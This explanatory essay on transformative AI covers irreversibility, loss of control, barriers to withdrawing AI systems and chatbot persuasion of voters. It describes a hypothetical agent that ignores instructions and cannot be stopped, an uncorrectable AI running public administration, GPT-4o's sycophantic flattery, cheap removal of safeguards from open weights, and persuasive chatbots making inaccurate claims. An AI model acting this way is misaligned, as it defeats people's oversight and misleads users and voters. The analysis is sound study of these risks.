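# Dangerous transformative AI: changes that are hard to reverse and that move control from people to AI

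## What do "transformative", "hard to reverse" and "control" mean?

Transformative artificial intelligence (transformative AI) refers to advances in AI that could change society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. The term covers benefits and harms, and includes both systems in use today and ones that nobody has built. Some of these advances could also move decisions from people to AI. That combination looks especially dangerous because, if the change were a mistake, people would find it hard to undo and would no longer be in a position to limit the damage.

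The phrase "significant and hard-to-reverse" comes from Cremer and Whittlestone (2021). Their paper, *Artificial Canaries*, proposes a way to find early warning signs of such advances. It mentions in passing machine learning that manages safety-critical infrastructure, language models that corrupt online information, and widespread automation of labour. It discusses two examples at length, the use of AI to manipulate voters and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at economically relevant tasks. These examples share only their possible effect on society, because voter manipulation is a way people use AI that requires nothing close to human-level ability, while HLMI is a level of ability, regardless of how people use it.

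### Other definitions of transformative AI

The term is older than this use of it, and earlier writers defined it by the size of the change. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and reserved the word for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added three developments that would probably qualify:

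- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI technology advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

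Karnofsky's definition does not require the change to be hard to reverse, but it brings in the idea indirectly. He picked the two revolutions because he believed they had brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization".

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set a lower bar, defining transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He chose this as an intermediate definition because some people used "transformative" for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution and others used it for the routine reorganisation of an industry. He thought a wide definition would let researchers join the broader conversation about AI but might distract them from the largest effects. He also thought an intermediate bar would keep them alert to changes that start small, since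 the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress the "extremely large magnitude" it had in mind.

Some changes count as transformative under one definition but not another. If AI permanently ruined free elections in a handful of countries and changed little else, that would probably not meet Karnofsky's definition. It would meet Dafoe's, because it is a radical change in power, and Cremer and Whittlestone's, because nobody could easily undo it. A sudden redistribution of wealth that the next government reversed could meet Dafoe's definition but not Cremer and Whittlestone's.

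### When is a change practically irreversible?

Cremer and Whittlestone took the idea of hard-to-reverse change from an earlier paper, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reviewed four existing definitions, including Karnofsky's and Dafoe's, and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. It was unclear, for example, how radical a "radical" change had to be, or what would count as "comparable to the industrial revolution". They then looked at technologies that had transformed societies in the past and identified practically irreversible change as their common feature. A change is practically irreversible if, once it has occurred, no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available.

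Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone based this on three parts of the account of irreversibility in Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013). The effects of an irreversible change last a long time, and people either cannot revoke it at all or could do so only at extreme cost. What it brings into being, damages or destroys is also something that nothing else could functionally replace. Electricity meets all three conditions. It has been part of daily life for well over a century. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect that trying to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, partly by disrupting healthcare and international trade. It also has no functional equivalent, since gas lamps could replace electric lights but could not power a hospital's ventilators.

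Dependence of this kind can make a change practically irreversible. A lasting change in incentives can do the same, even when nobody's daily routine depends on it. The invention of nuclear weapons changed the calculations of great powers in any conflict between them, and no government can make the others forget how to build a bomb. Both dependence and changed incentives are close to what economists call lock-in, where something is so entrenched that changing course is extremely difficult.

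The word "practically" matters because it is very hard to show that a change is irreversible in theory. It also makes reversibility depend on what particular people can do at a particular time. Under the test, a change counts as reversible if any motivated group could undo it. This includes a change that one rich government could reverse, even if that government has no wish to and the people who suffer from the change cannot. A change that counts as irreversible now may also become reversible later, because a later generation may have knowledge and resources that the first one lacked.

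Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise the second point themselves. They suggest that advanced AI might undo changes that people had considered practically irreversible, such as the economic inequality that colonialism left behind, but add that it could strengthen that inequality instead. Even if later AI could repair almost anything, only whoever directed it could make the repair, and only if they wanted to. How much the prospect of repair should reassure us therefore depends on who controls the AI, which the definition of transformative AI does not specify.

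Verbruggen treats reversibility as a matter of degree. His scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end. A change's place on it depends on how long the effects last, what revoking them would cost and how well something else could substitute for what is gone. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what people value. If a town's only newspaper closes, a new outlet can replace it for readers who simply want the news, but not for readers who want that particular newspaper, with its archive and its reporters. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone turn this scale into a yes-or-no test without specifying how high a cost counts as extreme, so reasonable people will disagree about cases in the middle. The terms are used loosely outside AI too. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*,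 a review of environmental research, found that 74.7% of the articles that made substantive use of such terms gave no explicit definition. Some uses of "irreversible" in that field are absolute, and others are relative to a particular period or area.

### Breadth, extremity and the three levels

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard layout, which dates from 1878, as an example of lock-in. Irreversibility alone does not distinguish it from the industrial revolution, so they add two dimensions. Breadth is the range of areas of life that a change affects, and extremity is the size of the change relative to its period.

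Electricity had broad effects. Economists class it as a general purpose technology, meaning one that starts with much room for improvement and comes to have wide use, many applications and many spillover effects. Nuclear weapons reshaped warfare and international relations but left most of the economy unchanged. To show how extreme a change can be, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world economic output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years. Both curves turn sharply upward at the industrial revolution, and no single technology has changed all such measures as much as that revolution did.

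From these pieces they build three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI could lead to practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical analogue is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare. They thought that AI capabilities already available when they wrote might be enough, through mass surveillance or swarms of armed drones.
- Transformative AI, in their stricter sense, could lead to practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life and society. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are the analogues, and a rise in productivity throughout the economy would be a key sign. Among the plausible routes they listed was further progress in language models.
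- Radically transformative AI meets the conditions for the middle level and could also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that had seemed practically irreversible. The analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They expected this level to come from systems able to perform the majority of economically relevant tasks.

The middle level unfortunately has the same name as the whole group. Cremer and Whittlestone's definition covers all three levels, which makes it more useful here because voter manipulation might never go beyond the narrow level.

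No single technology is an analogue for the third level. Historically, changes of that size seem to have come from clusters of technologies acting together with other social factors. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that AI may itself be such a cluster, since one set of underlying methods yields language processing, computer vision and robotics. They also acknowledge that the boundaries between levels are soft. They place surveillance at the narrow level, but if it made an authoritarian government much harder to remove, it would affect nearly everyone under that government. Assigning a technology to a level therefore depends on forecasting what people will do with it, and all three levels are defined only by a technology's potential effects.

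### High-level machine intelligence

HLMI is a plausible route to the radical level, but some definitions of it are more demanding than others. Katja Grace and colleagues, in a widely cited survey of AI researchers, defined it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cremer and Whittlestone's definition is much less demanding. It requires an AI system, or a collection of systems, to match an average human adult on the key cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Karnofsky quotes a third definition, which requires AI to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

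The first two definitions differ a lot. A system could match the average adult on every relevant cognitive measure and still do worse than a good surgeon or an experienced electrician, or cost more than either. Cremer and Whittlestone would count that system as HLMI, but Grace and colleagues would not. So two forecasters who agree about the technology can still give dates for HLMI that are years apart.

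In a footnote to *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop version of their paper, Cremer and Whittlestone explain that HLMI depends on an AI's cognitive ability, whether or not anyone has put it to work in place of people. A laboratory could therefore, in principle, reach HLMI without immediately changing the economy. The social change begins when organisations hand over the work, and perhaps the decisions, to AI.

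### Control

The definitions of Cremer and Whittlestone and of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not require control to pass from people to AI. Their model of a transformative technology is electricity, which makes no decisions. The condition that control moves to AI comes from a separate body of work on loss of control.

Control is people's ability to decide what an AI system or an institution does, to correct it and to stop it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject have often left the word undefined. They propose a broader meaning, the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them. That person or group also needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and enough capacity to deal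 with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system they rely on must pull in compatible directions. The narrower definition fits this account fairly well, since deciding corresponds to setting the goal, correcting to running the loop, and stopping to the most drastic intervention.

They observe that control is relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it. They also observe that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If automated systems disrupted the food supply badly enough, people would have lost control of something they care about, even though no machine controlled it.

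The two conditions, irreversibility and loss of control, are independent of each other, and an example exists for each combination:

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A computer-vision system has a racial bias, and its developers retrain it | A company's AI agent ignores its instructions, and staff cannot stop it until the hosting provider cuts it off |
| Practically irreversible | Society comes to depend on electricity | HLMI runs the economy and public administration, and nobody can correct it or stop it |

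Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat bias in AI systems as reversible because humanity has made much progress against racial and gender bias in the past century. They are judging society as a whole over a long period, but the harm to an individual can be permanent, as when someone spends a year in prison because of a false match.

The runaway agent is a made-up case, but it fits what *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls a "deviation". The paper ranks losses of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Deviations do some harm and are relatively easy to contain. At the other end is "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, including human extinction. Some authors count an event as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control. That definition would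 leave the upper right cell of the table empty and remove a useful distinction.

A change can be reversible even when some people can no longer stop the system that made it, because others may still control that system. If a company's staff lose control of their agent but the hosting provider does not, the provider can give control back to the staff. The change becomes practically irreversible only when nobody is left who could restore control.

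The lower right cell is the dangerous one because correcting a mistake takes somebody who notices it, wants to fix it and has the power to act. People could not give up electricity, but they could see that it was killing some of them, so they insulated the wires, fitted fuses and wrote safety codes. They can still choose how to generate it. The runaway agent does damage for an afternoon, and then the staff regain control of their system and repair what they can. In the lower right cell, people have lost the power to correct mistakes, and no later group can do it for them. Anything wrong with the arrangement at handover stays wrong, as does anything people later regret because their values have changed.

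Such a change need not turn out badly, since an AI system that governed well might leave people better off. More control is also not always better. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who points out that control over others can be wrong, as in slavery. Still, the outcome of the change would depend entirely on people having got things right beforehand.

The heading "people keep control" also doesn't specify which people. Dafoe warns of a robust totalitarianism in which lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders. That world belongs in the lower left cell for the ruler, but is very close to the lower right for everyone else. Similarly, when voters are manipulated, they lose some of their power to decide, normally to a campaign or a foreign government rather than to the software. Control passes to AI only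 if the people running the operation also let the system decide the operation's aims.

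## What makes a use of AI hard to withdraw?

Most uses of AI are easy to stop at first, because people can switch the system off and go back to what they did before. Some become harder to stop later, and may become practically irreversible. Five things can cause this: copies that nobody can recall, benefits that grow with each new adopter, the loss of the human skills needed to replace the system, users and firms that defend it, and rivals who gain if one party stops alone. Copies that nobody can recall take away the ability to stop, while the other four only make stopping harder.

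### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or remove the model for all its customers at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does, and anyone with the right hardware can copy and run it. Those copies keep working even if the developer later deletes the original files, so the developer's last chance to decide what the model can do is before publication.

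Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used that chance in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's results on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). If the company now decides that 81% was too high, it can do nothing about the copies already downloaded.

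Moonshot could instead have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but that protection is weak once the weights are public. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that a small team with the weights can remove many safeguards cheaply. They regard some measures as harder to undo, such as making a model unlearn a subject. Leaving the material out of the training data is probably also harder to undo, though someone with enough data and computing power could presumably train it back in.

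Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem either. Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and within a week someone had leaked it online. Even without leaks, other developers catch up. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3, so recalling GPT-3 would not have made its abilities unavailable.

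An open release sets a permanent minimum level of ability that anyone can have, and later releases can raise it quickly. TechInformed describes a test in which government agencies had models carry out a simulated attack on a computer network, step by step. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the most capable open-weight model for such work as of June 2026, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in mid-July, reached step 17. The leading US models averaged 28.5, so the most dangerous abilities were still in models that somebody could switch off.

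Openness also has benefits. According to Bernardi and colleagues, it spreads decision-making power, reduces market concentration and lets outsiders examine a model. It also protects users from a company that withdraws something they depend on. Since nobody can recall an open model, Bernardi and colleagues recommend that society work on the later stages of harm. For example, a company could reduce the damage from fraudulent emails written by AI by making its employees' contact details harder to find, training staff to recognise the emails and limiting how many people can open sensitive files.

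### Returns that grow with each adopter

A system that someone could switch off may still be hard to give up because everybody else uses it. The best-known account of how this happens is the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He had set out the model at length in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever of two new technologies offers the higher payoff at that moment and then keeps it. Half the adopters naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each adoption of a technology raises its payoff for later adopters.

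Suppose that firms are choosing between two AI systems, with numbers invented for the purpose. Before anybody has adopted either, half of the firms value A at 20 and B at 11, and the other half value B at 20 and A at 11. Each earlier adoption of a system adds 2 to its value for everyone. A firm with a natural preference for B then chooses as follows:

| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Value of A to this firm | Value of B to this firm | Choice |
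|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 20 | B |
| 7 | 3 | 25 | 26 | B |
| 8 | 3 | 27 | 26 | A |
| 53 | 3 | 117 | 26 | A |

A firm that prefers B still chooses it when A is four adopters ahead, but chooses A when A is five ahead. After that, firms of both kinds choose A, and each adoption makes A more attractive to the next firm. In general, everyone chooses A once its lead exceeds the size of the preference for B divided by the gain from each adoption. This threshold is (b − a)/s, where b and a are the starting values of B and A to the firms that prefer B, and s is the gain per adoption. Here it is (20 − 11)/2, or 4.5. By the same reasoning, everyone would have chosen B if B had taken a lead of five.

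Until one system is five ahead, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats it as that problem, and each system's odds depend on how far away each tipping point is. At the start, A has a 50% chance of taking the whole market. A lead of one raises this to 60%, and a lead of three raises it to 80%. On average, it takes 25 adoptions for one system to get five ahead. Neither system is better for the firms as a group, but one of them ends up with every new customer because of who happened to arrive first.

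The example also shows why timing matters for withdrawal. When A is five ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next firm with a preference for B to choose it. When A is 50 ahead, the subsidy would have to be more than 91. Arthur warned that governments could find it very hard to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy to the trailing one has no effect and a large one drives out the leader.

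Some AI services seem to improve with use. In its notice on retiring an older model, GPT-4o, OpenAI said that user feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A company with more users gets more such feedback. But Arthur also observed that rival technologies can share a market if the gains from learning level off, and AI developers still share theirs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 from the US developer Anthropic and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Customers with such close substitutes are not very locked in to any one of them.

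Lock-in to AI in general seems more likely. Suppose A is giving a task to AI and B is having people do it. As firms move to A, training courses close and experienced staff retire, so the value of B falls rather than staying constant, and the tipping point comes sooner than in the example.

A choice can be hard to reverse without being a bad one. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three situations that Liebowitz and Margolis think other economists confuse. In the first, early choices commit people to a path that is as good as any other. In the second, the path turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people end up on a worse path even though a better one was known and within reach. Only the third is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it needs unusual conditions.

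Liebowitz and Margolis argue this using one of Arthur's own numerical examples. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so he picks A, and so does everyone after him. If all adopters share in the later gains, B would have been the better choice for any group larger than thirty. They say the outcome depends on who knows this. If the adopters know it and expect a large market, they will choose B from the start. If nobody knows it, nobody could have done better. If only a few people know it, they can make money by acquiring B, paying early adopters to join and recovering the cost from later ones. With 100 adopters, the owner of B could afford up to 2,090 in such payments, and the owner of A only 1,450. Arthur's model leaves this out because Arthur assumed that nobody owns or prices the technologies.

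Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the standard story that VHS was inferior to Betamax but beat it through an early lead. Betamax went on sale first and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS launched in the US in 1977 and overtook Betamax within months, because its larger cassette could record for longer.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is persuasive about whether markets choose badly, but it does not show that those choices are easy to reverse. They accept that even a harmless path may be costly to leave, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "lock-in" in that sense, without implying that the path is bad. The argument also applies less well to AI than to video recorders. An owner who steers customers to the better product earns money from the customers' gains, but usually earns nothing from sparing other people harm. Liebowitz and Margolis also set aside mistakes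 that nobody could have foreseen, since no one was at fault. With a technology as new as AI, such mistakes may be the main reason for wanting to be able to reverse a choice.

### Loss of the skill that would replace the system

Going back to people works only if people can still do the job. The most direct evidence on whether they can comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool to spot such growths in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the tool was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three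 months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one of these growths, called adenomas. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI assistance raised detection by 8.1 points. If both figures are right, a clinic that gave up the tool would lose that gain and detect adenomas less often than it did before adopting it.

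The drop may have other causes. The researchers did not randomise the comparison between the two periods, and the patients differed somewhat in sex and age. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains. She also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so doctors may have had less time for each one. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

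A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they gave it up. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this rate changed little, from 28.3% before to 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. The tool helped this group while they had it, and the difference between the first and last phases was not statistically significant.

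Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Skill could decline during use and recover afterward. Two other results also count against lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after an AI tool was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

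The Norwegian trial is more informative about withdrawal because its doctors gave the tool up, but it is not conclusive. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes a modest change hard to detect. Every doctor had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial started. Neither trial can show what would happen after twenty years of use, when most of the doctors who had worked without AI would have retired and a hospital might have nobody to teach the others how to work without it.

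### Users and firms that defend it

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI could technically have kept the old model offline, but Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for GPT-4o back.

Part of what people missed about GPT-4o was a trait that had worried OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style, to which some users had become attached. A few months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update for taking the same tendency too far. So a trait that gives a developer reason to remove a system can also lead users to fight to keep it. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY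 versions* (2026) reports that some users began building their own versions when OpenAI announced the final retirement.

Firms that have built products on a model have a more ordinary reason to defend it, since they would have to rebuild and retest those products if it were withdrawn. OpenAI spared them this work, at least for a time. Its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, says that GPT-4o remains available through the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. Both groups have an advantage in any dispute because they know exactly what they stand to lose, while the people who would benefit from a withdrawal may each gain only a little and never hear about it.

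### Rivals who gain if one party stops alone

A developer may be willing to hold back only if its competitors do too. If it stops alone, it loses customers, and the ability it was worried about becomes available anyway. Moonshot's release is a mild example. Moonshot reported that V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek, solved 85.7% of the tasks on the hacking test, compared with 81% for its own Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's restraint limited what its own model added, but someone looking for an open model to attack software could still choose DeepSeek's stronger one.

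Governments face the same problem with one another. Bernardi and colleagues expect some countries to remain more permissive even if others make safeguards compulsory. They also cite Mistral, a French developer that has released some models without safeguards so that users can test and refine their own.

Still, Moonshot made its cuts without waiting for DeepSeek. They probably cost it little, since few paying customers want a model for breaking into computers and the model stayed within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on coding. Companies can take cheap precautions despite competition, but they are much less likely to give up a product that earns a lot of money.

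### Four cases of withdrawal

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to remove the update on April 28. By the next day every free user was back on an earlier version and paying users were to follow, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI didn't need anyone else's agreement because the model ran on its own servers. Users lost almost nothing, since the earlier version was a few days old and worked in the same way. The main harm had already been done to people who took the model's advice in those few days, when ChatGPT had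 about 500 million active users. Undoing a system's effects takes a separate act from switching it off, as when Romania reran its presidential election.

The final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI restored the model in August 2025 for paying subscribers only, and retired it on February 13, 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure is a weak measure of preference, because most users no longer had the option. It may also represent many people, since 0.1% of 500 million users would be half a million. OpenAI had also made its newer models warmer and let people adjust their style, which gave those who had liked GPT-4o something closer to it. OpenAI had the same technical control in August and February, but by February fewer people were using the model and the substitute was better.

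On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). For nineteen days, customers had to use Anthropic's less advanced models or go to a competitor, and Anthropic risked losing those who left for good. The government also had some influence over Anthropic's American competitors, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

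The US government had no such power over Moonshot. Two weeks after Anthropic's models returned, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the model scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks at a slightly lower cost. Moonshot later published the weights, so if the US order had lasted into the autumn, Anthropic's customers could have moved to a model that no government could take offline.

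California's action against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was narrower. On November 11, 2026, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars stayed on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Passengers could take a slower route or a car with a human driver.

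The pause may have put some passengers at greater risk by leading them to switch to human drivers. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, though it is uncertain whether the same holds on freeways. The pause may also last a while. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

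### What made withdrawal possible

In all these cases one company controlled every running copy of the model, so the company could decide to withdraw it or a government could order the withdrawal. If the weights had been open, none of the withdrawals would have worked, because an order to Anthropic would have stopped the copies on Anthropic's servers but not anyone else's.

Besides control, a withdrawal required that people have something else to use, as OpenAI found in August 2025. They could use the previous week's version of the model, a competitor's model, or a taxi with a driver. Most of these substitutes were already in use, so nobody had to rebuild them first. Each withdrawal was also partial. OpenAI removed one update and later one model among several, the Commerce Department's order covered two models, and California closed one type of road to the cars. The companies could keep serving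 most of their customers, so they had less reason to resist.

The problems that prompted the quick withdrawals were also easy to see. Users noticed the flattery within days, and a taxi in a construction zone is plainly visible. Loss of skill is harder to see. The Polish colonoscopies took place between September 2021 and March 2022, and the study came out in August 2025. For more than three years, a clinic would have had no published evidence of this kind that its doctors might be getting worse, and meanwhile the tool would have become a normal part of their work.

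None of the four cases shows what happens when AI is withdrawn after the substitute for it has gone. California could take driverless cars off the freeways at short notice because nearly everyone there still knows how to drive.

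## How strongly can AI change how people vote?

In 2021, it seemed plausible that AI was bad at manipulating voters because it was bad at conversation. Cremer and Whittlestone used this to illustrate how to look for early warning signs. People targeted by social bots, automated accounts that pose as human, often left the chat once they realised they were talking to a bot. If that was the main obstacle, better language processing would make manipulation cheaper and more effective.

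Language models have since removed it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment in which participants could leave after two exchanges with a chatbot and still be paid. On average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes of political argument. Recognising the machine no longer protects people much either. In the voter experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and many still moved towards its candidate. For anyone trying to persuade voters this way, the harder problem now is getting them to start the conversation.

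### What one conversation does

The first trials of AI persuasion found modest effects. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reviewed them in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) and concluded that models wrote political messages about as well as people do. Messages by GPT-3 raised support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2–4%. Three studies tested whether tailoring a message to its reader helped, and none found a significant gain.

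Most of those trials used text that people read, but conversation is more persuasive. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and were compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A chat with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o, from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points. A month after chats with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

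The study's main purpose was to find out which features of a model make it persuasive:

- Training a model with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points.
- Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.
- The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best, and sent that one. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o.
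- An instruction to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive.
- Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

The old worry about microtargeting looks somewhat misplaced. The models persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims, and the more claims they made, the less accurate the claims were. Overall, 81% were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. They estimated that a model with every feature set for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not significantly increase its effect, so lying does not seem to explain the persuasion. David Rand, a senior author of both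 this study and Lin's, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that accuracy falls because a model that must keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

Opinions about policy are easier to move than votes, so the experiments by Lin and colleagues, which tested support for candidates, are more relevant here. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025. Each participant chatted with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of preference, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Science News reports the larger shift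 among Harris voters instead, but Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) agrees with Waldron. In Canada and Poland, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

These chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. In all three countries, though, those arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study.

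A 10-point shift in preference does not mean that 10 voters in 100 switch. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on the scale still votes for the same candidate. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day:

| Country | Chatbot's candidate | Extra support, in percentage points, compared with people whose chatbot backed the rival |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
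| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

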